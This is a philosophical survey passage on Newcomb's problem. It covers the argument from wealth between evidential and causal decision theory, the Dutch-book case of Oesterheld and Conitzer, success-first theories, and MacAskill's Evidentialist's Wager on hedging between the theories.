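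### Whether two-boxers had the opportunity

Wells tries to break the deadlock with a case called Bluecomb. An observer looks at each participant and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the participant has blue eyes. A blue-eyed man takes one box every month, and a green-eyed man takes both. The blue-eyed man becomes far richer, but only because of his eyes, and he forgoes $1,000 each time by leaving the other box. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers are rich for the same kind of reason. They tend to have the property the scan detects, and the predictor offers the million only to people who have it.

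One-boxers can accept everything about Bluecomb and still reject the comparison with Newcomb's problem. Bluecomb's participants know their eye colour, so taking one box gives them no new evidence about it, and EDT also recommends taking both, as Wells notes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what the scan showed, and her choice is her best evidence about it.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the causalist's claim about opportunities with an example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. In a later version, Jones is about to vote in the 2008 US presidential election. A neurosurgeon, Black, has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a pattern that always precedes a decision to vote for McCain. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. Jones votes for Obama on his own, so Black does nothing.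 People who use such examples usually say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

Ahmed changes the story into a Newcomb problem. Jones can press button M or button O, and pressing O pays him $1,000. The chip looks for a pattern that always precedes pressing M. If it finds one, Black reprograms the machine so that either button also pays $1,000,000. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. By the reasoning about the election, he had no opportunity to press M without getting the million. But nobody was preventing him from pressing M. He therefore had an opportunity to get the million, and can't excuse getting only $1,000 by saying that he lacked one.

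A causalist can escape Ahmed's argument by rejecting the usual verdict on the election. If she holds fixed that the chip detected nothing, she can say that Jones could have voted for McCain and that Black would not have intervened. Ahmed allows for this, since he claims only that nobody can accept both the usual verdict on the election and the causalist's excuse in the case with the buttons. His argument is therefore a problem only for causalists who agree with Frankfurt.

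Causalists can also measure success differently. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer concludes that rational people are good at creating wealth in the long run rather than at having it. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer always adds $1,000 to what the predictor's decision gives her, while a one-boxer adds nothing. One-boxers will object that this measure already treats the predictor's decision as independent of the agent's choice.

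### Cases where evidentialists end up poorer

Some causalists have turned the argument from wealth against EDT. Frank Arntzenius proposed an example in which, he claimed, people who follow EDT foreseeably do worse than people who follow CDT. In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) used Dummett's conditions for believing that one's act can affect the past to argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They also argued that the example averages the winnings over the wrong population of acts.

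Wells agrees that Arntzenius's argument is unsound and offers a new case. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent must take the box, but she can either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is obviously foolish so far. But after the coin has settled what is in the box, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay, and then sets a light:

- If the box contains the check and the predictor expects her to take it for free, the light is on.
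- If the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects her to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on.

The agent can either look at the light before deciding whether to pay for the box, or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it. If the predictor is perfect, people who look get the following results on average.

| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
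| Takes the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |
| Pays $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |

In each column, people who pay do better by $333. They do worse overall because they see the light on in only a quarter of cases, compared with three-quarters for people who take the box for free. An evidentialist who looks will pay for the box whatever she sees. If she foresees this, looking is worth −$2,000 to her. Avoiding the light costs $2,000, but she will then take the box for free, so she values avoiding it at −$1,000 and chooses to do so. A causalist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Everyone has the same chance of getting the check, so Wells concludes that the causalist is richer because she chooses better.

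In reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which this is true. It distinguishes four problems that the example might describe, and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all four. In the table, among people who have seen the same light, those who pay for the box are richer, so an evidentialist can say that Wells compares the wrong groups. But this doesn't explain away the $2,000 she spends to protect herself from a later choice that she expects to make and that EDT would then recommend.

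### Success that generalises

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Preston Greene (2018) thinks one-boxers are right to judge decision theories by results but wrong to think that this supports EDT. Greene points out that EDT's success disappears when both boxes are transparent. An evidentialist who can see what is in the boxes takes both, so an accurate predictor leaves her only $1,000, the same amount a causalist gets. Someone whose theory tells her to take one box even when she can see the contents usually gets the million.

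Greene compares a decision theorist to a scientist who tests a drug by changing one factor, controlling for others and measuring the results. If the factor is the act, we hold the prediction fixed and find that two-boxing gains an extra $1,000. If the factor is the person's decision theory, we let the predictor examine each person after she has adopted it. People with a one-boxing theory then end up richer, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so both experiments favour smoking. Greene wants a theory that recommends one-boxing in both the opaque and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

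On this view, the predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever theory leads them to do it, so she does not reward irrationality as such. This distinguishes Newcomb's problem from a story in which a demon kills everyone who follows CDT. Greene agrees that the demon story would be no evidence against CDT. The point is fair, but a two-boxer can accept it and still say that her opaque box was already empty when she chose.

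Finding a theory that passes Greene's test has proved hard. David Gauthier proposed that an agent act on the plan it would have been best to adopt earlier, but he did not say how much earlier. Edward McClennen's version requires the agent to have actually resolved to follow the plan, so it recommends taking both boxes to anyone who had no warning of the prediction. Christopher Meacham's version has her follow the strategy she would have chosen with her initial credences, before she had any evidence. If she evaluates that strategy causally, she needs to know how likely it would have seemed then that the prediction had not yet been made, and there may be no answer. Greene finds none of these proposals fully satisfactory and suggests that FDT might do better.

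Suppose also that the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born. Then the agent's theory can't have influenced the forecast, and Greene says that an experiment on such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's theory. So Greene's reason for one-boxing does not apply in this case. But one-boxers would still be richer, and their wealth was supposed to make the argument persuasive.

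### An offer that causalists accept at a loss

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer gains $1,000 and can say that she would have done worse by taking one box. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where she can't say this. A seller offers her two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box he predicted she would not buy, and both of them believe his prediction is 75% likely to be right.

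| Seller's prediction | Buyer's credence in it | In B1 | In B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He will buy B1 | p₁ | $0 | $3 |
| He will buy B2 | p₂ | $3 | $0 |
| He will buy neither | p₀ | $3 | $3 |

Under CDT, the buyer uses his present credences about what is in the boxes. His credence that B1 is full is p₀ + p₂, and his credence that B2 is full is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box is worth at least

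0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50,

and CDT recommends buying. But whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it is full, so the average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT uses this second calculation and recommends buying nothing. The same calculation gives the seller an average profit of 25 cents, so she has a reason to seek out causalists as buyers.

The causalist can't say he lacked the opportunity to do better. When the seller predicts correctly which box he will buy, he loses a dollar. He would have lost nothing by declining and gained $2 by choosing the other box. Once he has paid his dollar and knows which box he bought, he too will expect to have lost money, so he can't dismiss the figure of −$0.25 as simply EDT's way of counting.

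Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to declining on Tuesday. If he knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday, he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He is then certain to have lost $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals a Dutch book if it guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them.

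Like the evidentialist in Wells's example, the buyer pays to avoid a later choice that his own theory recommends. The evidentialist's choice would change because the light gives her new evidence, whereas the buyer learns nothing important between Monday and Tuesday and loses no influence over the boxes. He changes his mind only because CDT treats a choice he is making now differently from one he expects to make later.

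### How causalists can answer

The seller needs to do only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection a causalist might make that no one could predict him well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. Under CDT, buying the better-looking box is still worth at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05, but the buyer's average return is 0.45 × $2.10 − $1, a loss of 5.5 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for playing rock-paper-scissors that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can predict him perfectly.

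He could also toss a coin that the seller can't predict. Each box would then be full at least half the time, and he would make a profit. But CDT never gives him a positive reason to toss the coin, since he would consider it only when the two boxes already seemed equally good. The seller can also discourage him by watching for a coin toss and emptying both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose his dollar, so CDT recommends choosing a box without tossing.

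Requiring a ratifiable option does not help. Whichever box he has decided to buy, the other looks better, and if he has decided to buy neither, both are probably full and he should buy one. A version of CDT that chooses a whole plan in advance avoids Monday's fee, but it still buys a box when there is only one decision. It also has an odd consequence in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor examines her on Friday, and she chooses her boxes on Saturday. If she must follow the plan she would have chosen before her first decision, the addition of the peppermint decision is enough to make her take one box.

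Another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's suggestions works better. The buyer could consider several sets of credences and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. B1 and B2 each look bad on credences that make that box probably empty, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing looks better there on any credences. But many people would reject the rule's pessimism in ordinary decisions.

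A causalist could instead dismiss the case as too strange to matter, or accept the loss and deny that Dutch books reveal irrationality. Neither answer is attractive, since causalists themselves rely on Newcomb's problem, which is also strange, and a common argument for maximising expected utility is that people who don't are open to Dutch books. Spencer and Wells, who defend two-boxing without the dominance principle, may be freer to decline the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. They seem right about the version of CDT that values each option by a single set of credences. But the case doesn't show that two-boxing is irrational, since someone can take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and still decline this offer.

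### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander proposes defining the performance of a decision theory d as E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if a policy-maker made the whole population follow d, perhaps through education.

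In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small prize and z the large one. Suppose the predictor would forecast two-boxing with probability q₂ if everyone followed CDT, and with probability q₁ if everyone followed EDT. Then

E(U(CDT)) = x + z(1 − q₂)

E(U(EDT)) = z(1 − q₁)

and CDT performs better when q₂ − q₁ is less than x/z. With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor goes only by people's age and education, a new theory would not change her forecasts, and CDT comes out $1,000 ahead. If she studies how people reason, so that q₂ is 0.9 and q₁ is 0.1, EDT comes out $799,000 ahead.

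The policy-maker could also have everyone take both boxes with some probability p. If q(p) is the resulting chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing, the average winnings are

xp + z(1 − q(p)).

Raising p slightly adds to these winnings if q rises more slowly than x/z, and reduces them if q rises faster. If q always rises more slowly, everyone should take both boxes, and if it always rises faster, everyone should take one. Between these extremes, Sjölander says that the best policy is the value of p at which q rises at the rate x/z. This is correct only if q rises faster and faster as p increases. Otherwise, that value of p can be the worst policy.

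Two invented predictors show the difference. Each runs two independent simulations of every participant. The first forecasts two-boxing only if both simulations take both boxes, so q = p². The equation gives p = 0.0005, and people win $1,000,000.25 on average, which is 25 cents more than if everyone took one box. The second forecasts two-boxing if at least one simulation takes both boxes, so q = 1 − (1 − p)². The equation gives p = 0.9995, and people win $999.75 on average. That is less than the $1,000 they would get if everyone took both boxes, and far less than the million if everyone took one.

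### Acts, rules and dispositions

Sjölander's test evaluates rules for a population, and a two-boxer can accept its results. If teaching people to take one box would cause the predictor to fill more boxes, CDT recommends teaching them to do so. For the same reason, an agent who follows CDT would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her. None of this implies that someone already facing the boxes should take only one. That conclusion requires the further premise that a rational act is whatever the best rule recommends, which two-boxers reject.

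The test also favours causalists in one respect, because it measures the effect of changing which theory people follow. An evidentialist might instead compare the winnings of people who already follow each theory. The two methods can give different results when the predictor relies on age and education. One-boxers could be much richer than two-boxers because the predictor expects people of their age and education to take one box, even though teaching two-boxers to take one box would not change any forecast. Sjölander counts only the effects of imposing a theory, and so assumes from the start that a mere correlation between theories and riches does not matter.

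Testing a theory by imposing it on everyone can also give the wrong result when each person's payoff depends on what others choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a test would favour cooperation even between strangers whose choices are unrelated, because everyone is richer if all cooperate than if all defect. But a player who alone switched from defecting to cooperating would make herself poorer. Sjölander assumes that agents act independently and leaves interactions between them for later work.

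One could avoid this difficulty by testing a disposition in a single agent, as Gauthier and Greene do in different ways. The result then depends on when the test begins. Being disposed to take one box makes the agent richer if she acquires the disposition before the predictor examines her, but costs her $1,000 if she acquires it afterwards. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree on both results and still disagree about which result should guide her when she stands in front of the boxes.

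## Choosing when unsure which dependence counts

An agent who finds both sides of this dispute persuasive still has to decide how many boxes to take. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick suggested that she give some weight to each theory. He thought it unreasonable to place "absolute confidence" in any single principle for such cases (quoted in Schmidtz and Wright).

### Nozick's weights

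Let w be the weight the agent gives to EDT and 1 − w the weight she gives to CDT. The decision value of an option A is then

D(A) = w × V(A) + (1 − w) × U(A),

where V(A) and U(A) are its values under EDT and CDT. Suppose w is 0.2, the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the small prize is k dollars instead of the usual $1,000. EDT favours one box by 800,000 − k and CDT favours both by k, so one-boxing comes out ahead by

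0.2 × (800,000 − k) − 0.8 × k = 160,000 − k.

| Small prize | Lead of one box under EDT | Lead of both boxes under CDT | Lead of one box with w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $799,000 | $1,000 | $159,000 |
| $100,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| $200,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | −$40,000 |

The agent takes one box if the small prize is below $160,000 and both if it is above, even though her weights and her opinion of the predictor stay the same. She would take both boxes for a single extra dollar if she gave EDT no weight, and would turn down any small prize under $800,000 if she gave it all the weight. Schmidtz and Wright agree with Nozick that nobody is that confident in either theory. With the usual prizes, though, one-boxing wins whenever w, the weight on EDT, is above 0.00125.

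Nozick didn't mean these weights as credences. He thought that both principles have real force and that the weights measure how much each has. MacAskill objects that this leaves the weights unexplained. If they are the agent's credences in the two theories, it is clear where they come from and why she should average. (Kment's theory also averages the two values, but it weights them by a credence about whether the past and the laws determine the act.)

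In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) argues that weighting by credence also makes sense of intuitions that seem to conflict. People side with CDT about the smoking lesion and with EDT about the Psychopath Button, and he suggests that they are hedging and that more is at stake for EDT in the second case. This explanation depends heavily on the numbers. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the lesion, with the credences used earlier, EDT favours refraining by $587,000 and CDT favours smoking by $1,000, a ratio of 587 to 1. In the earlier button example, the ratio is only 21 to 1. An agent with a credence of 0.02 in EDT would then refrain from smoking and press the button, the reverse of what most people recommend. MacAskill imagines much lower stakes for the smoker, but people seem to approve of smoking even when the stakes are high.

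### Reasons to hedge

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2020) offers three arguments for giving weight to both CDT and EDT. The first uses two variants of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. If the small prize is $980,000, each option is worth $990,000 under EDT, while CDT favours taking both boxes by $980,000. If the small prize is nothing, CDT is indifferent and EDT favours taking one box by $980,000. Someone unsure between the theories should surely take both boxes in the first variant and one in the second, even though neither theory requires both choices, because each choice is best on one theory and no worse on the other.

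In the second argument, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease, and the visible box holds a stick of gum. Most people would feel that taking both boxes risks a million lives for some gum. Now suppose the visible box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either nothing or a million doses and the gum. Leaving the visible doses behind seems reckless. In each case, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, but intuition favors whichever theory has more at stake. MacAskill and colleagues also report their own study, in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

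A causalist can explain the same pattern without doubting CDT if, as in Ninan's argument, she has a small credence c that her choice influences what is in the opaque box. CDT then tells her to leave the gum in the first case and take the visible million in the other. Schmidtz and Wright explain one-boxing this way. They picture an opaque box on a distant stage, with someone thumping around underneath, and say that the stakes are then too high to trust the assurance that nothing can change its contents. If the agent has the box under her arm and is on her way out, they think she should obviously accept an extra thousand. MacAskill answers that he would still take one box if ten thousand lives replaced the gum. A causalist would agree with him only if c were above 1%. That is a lot of doubt about a stipulated fact, but it isn't absurd for someone imagining a strange story.

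The third argument does not depend on such intuitions. Suppose a book from the distant future proves which decision theory is correct, and reading it costs $5. An agent with lives at stake should pay. But CDT and EDT each imply that she would do better to save the $5 and make the choice it already recommends. Some standard of good choice must therefore take into account her uncertainty about which theory is correct. MacAskill and colleagues admit that neither this argument nor the first shows that she should weigh the theories by how much is at stake under each, though they consider this the natural next step.

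### The Wager

The Wager itself starts from a moral version of Newcomb's problem. One box holds a dose of the cure, and the opaque box holds ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Each dose saves a life. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time,

V(one box) = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1,

so EDT favours one box by 8.8 lives, and CDT favours both by one life. An agent with a credence of 0.01 in EDT and 0.99 in CDT should take both boxes, because 0.01 × 8.8 is far less than 0.99 × 1.

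Suppose that N other people, far away in space or time, face the same kind of problem, and that each is one percentage point more likely to take one box given that she does. This correlation is like the one between twins in a prisoner's dilemma, but much weaker and spread over many people. Her choice is evidence about how many lives all of them save, so under EDT 8.8 × (1 + 0.01N) lives are at stake. She has no causal influence on any of these people, so under CDT the stakes remain one life.

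| Correlated people | Lives at stake under EDT | Lives at stake under CDT | Weighted lead of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 1 | −0.90 |
| 1,025 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 888.8 | 1 | 7.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 88,008.8 | 1 | 879.10 |

The two options tie at 1,025 people. With 10,000, an agent who is 99% sure that CDT is correct should take one box. MacAskill and colleagues consider their numbers conservative, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. They conclude that an altruist who is unsure between the theories should usually follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is far more likely to be correct. They add that the same argument favours FDT over CDT.

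A causalist would object that the agent leaves the visible dose behind even though she is 99% sure that doing so lets someone die and helps nobody.

### One scale for both theories

The weighted column makes sense only if a life saved according to EDT counts the same as a life saved according to CDT. Moral philosophers face a similar problem when comparing the stakes in rival moral theories, and they have no agreed solution. MacAskill and colleagues think the comparison is easier here because CDT and EDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good the outcomes are, so both can use the agent's own values. Joyce's representation theorem also allows those values to be derived from the agent's preferences. Supposing something trivially true fixes the values, because evidential and causal supposition agree in that case.

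MacAskill and colleagues defend this scale against the suspicion that it favours EDT from the start. Some philosophers reject a similar comparison between total and average utilitarianism, because if the two agree about a world with one person, the stakes in a large population are far higher for total utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues' counterexample is a case where the correlation lowers EDT's stakes. A donor's first box holds $10,000 for charity, and the opaque one may hold $20,000. Her evil twin, whose choice always matches hers, faces boxes with half these amounts and gives to a cause that undoes the charity's work. CDT favours taking both boxes by $10,000. EDT would favour taking one box by $9,600 without the twin, but the twin's matching choice halves this to $4,800.

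The reply proves that EDT need not win on this scale, though according to the same paper such cases are rare once many people are involved. The shared scale still seems right. The agent has one view of how good it is to save ten lives, so anyone who shrinks EDT's stakes to give CDT equal influence has to explain why those lives should count for less.

### Caring about distant people

A selfish agent gains nothing from what people elsewhere do, so the evidential stakes never grow for her and the Wager does not apply to her choice about the ordinary million. An altruist who cares less about distant people can still accept the Wager. If each of them mattered to her a thousandth as much as someone nearby, she would need about a million correlated people instead of about a thousand. The argument fails if her concern falls off steeply with distance or levels off once enough lives are at stake.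 It also assumes she judges acts only by their outcomes. Someone who feels a special duty to use the dose in front of her could care about everyone and still refuse to leave it.

### Who is correlated with whom

Neal's calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives some support to the figure of one percentage point. In it, an agent who had watched 100 similar people play got about that much evidence from her own choice. If she had watched a million, her choice would provide roughly one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. She would then need over ten million correlated people, which is still a tiny fraction of Bostrom's estimate.

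Identifying these people is harder. Someone who takes one box because of the Wager has reasoned in an unusual way, so her choice may be little evidence of what people who have never thought about decision theory would choose. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) models how agents with different values might cooperate because their decisions are correlated, but it leaves open how to tell whether two decisions are dependent. Even fewer people count for someone whose doubts about CDT favour FDT, because FDT requires more than a statistical similarity between decisions.

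Some people may also be anti-correlated with the agent, tending to take both boxes when she takes one. If there are as many of them as correlated people, the evidence cancels out. MacAskill and colleagues give two replies:

- Unless she has reason to think herself unusual, she should infer that most people who resemble her choose as she does.
- An exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence, and if anti-correlated people were in the majority, EDT would have high stakes in favour of taking both boxes.

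The second reply doesn't work on its own, because EDT's stakes depend on the balance the agent expects, not the actual balance. Suppose she thinks correlated people are equally likely to outnumber the others by a million or be outnumbered by a million. She can be certain that the numbers are unequal, but the correlated people's expected lead is zero, and her choice is no evidence about the total number of lives saved.

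The argument therefore depends on the inference from her own case, but that inference only has to make one of the two possibilities slightly more likely than the other. If her credences in them are 0.51 and 0.49, the expected lead is 20,000 people, which is enough for the Wager to work. The same holds for evil twins, who choose as she does but want the opposite. She knows that at least one agent, herself, has both her way of choosing and her values, and evolution probably gives most reasoning creatures some shared preferences, such as for happiness over suffering. This seems enough to support the Wager, though an agent who regards distant minds as wholly unpredictable could disagree.

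### Small credences and very large stakes

MacAskill and colleagues first say that an agent should follow the theory with higher stakes if her credences in the two "aren't very different", but their example has credences of 0.01 and 0.99, and the argument works with credences much further apart. If one in a million of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people faces such a problem, with the same weak correlation, a credence in EDT of about one in 880 million is enough for the argument to work.

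This resembles Pascal's Wager, in which a small chance of infinite reward is supposed to justify belief in God. The usual objection is that other possible gods would reward different conduct. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, makes the more general objection that high-stakes, improbable claims are easy to multiply, so anyone who gives one a significant probability needs to provide a substantial argument for it. EDT has more support than an invented god because serious philosophers defend it with arguments, and a credence of 1% does not seem reckless. A credence of one in 880 million has no such support, and someone who applies the weighting rule to credences that small would also have to consider every strange decision theory with still higher stakes.

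A critic in the online discussion *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer* would instead give EDT no credence, because it recommends paying in XOR blackmail. Another participant replies that this standard might leave no decision theory with any credence. The critic also accepts that the Wager works for someone with some credence in FDT, which recommends refusing to pay. Zero credence is a very strong verdict on a theory whose defenders have considered the case and can consistently accept its advice.

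If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of the agent, any credence in EDT above zero may be enough to favour one-boxing. But adding up the value of each act no longer shows which is better, because infinitely many people save lives whether the copies take one box or both. MacAskill and colleagues therefore compare the acts within larger and larger regions around the agent, and count an act as better if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. One-boxing is better by this rule, provided that correlated people outnumber anti-correlated ones in all sufficiently large regions.

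Awkwardly, the rule's ranking can reverse if the same people are moved so that those whom anti-correlated agents save are closer to her, even though nobody's welfare has changed. Philosophers who reject such reversals have to accept that many infinite worlds cannot be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably hold a view that supports the Wager.

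### A causal or an evidential rule for uncertainty

An agent who averages the two theories must also decide which credences to use as weights. A causal rule uses her present credence in each theory, because her act cannot influence which one is correct. An evidential rule uses the credence she would have after learning of her act. The two rules almost always give the same weights, and they agree about the Wager unless taking one box is itself evidence for EDT.

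MacAskill constructs a case where they disagree. Sophie thinks that what typical people do in Newcomb problems is evidence about which theory is correct, and she considers herself typical. Her credence in EDT is 0.51. It would rise to 0.52 if she took one box and fall to 0.40 if she took both. The table gives the value of each option in millions of lives.

| | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
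| One box | 2 | 2 |
| Both boxes | 1 | 3 |

Taking one box is worth 2 on either rule. Taking both is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 on the causal rule and 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.2 on the evidential rule. The evidential rule therefore recommends taking both boxes, and Sophie will almost certainly save a million lives instead of two million. MacAskill takes this as evidence for a causal rule and as a reason to doubt one-boxers' argument from wealth against CDT. An evidentialist can fairly answer that Sophie does badly because she gives so much weight to CDT. If she were certain of EDT, she would take one box and save two million.

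The agent may also doubt that she should average at all. She could instead use a rule called My Favourite Theory and follow whichever theory she thinks most likely, so someone who is 99% sure of CDT would take both boxes. If she is unsure between this rule and averaging, she needs a further rule for that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill has replied that the regress is harmless when every rule she takes seriously recommends the same act, but in the Wager the two rules recommend different acts. If she weighs the rules by their stakes, averaging wins for the same reason that EDT did, and if she follows the likelier rule, her choice depends on which rule she thinks likelier. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume that it has some solution, so their conclusion holds only for an agent who ought to hedge.
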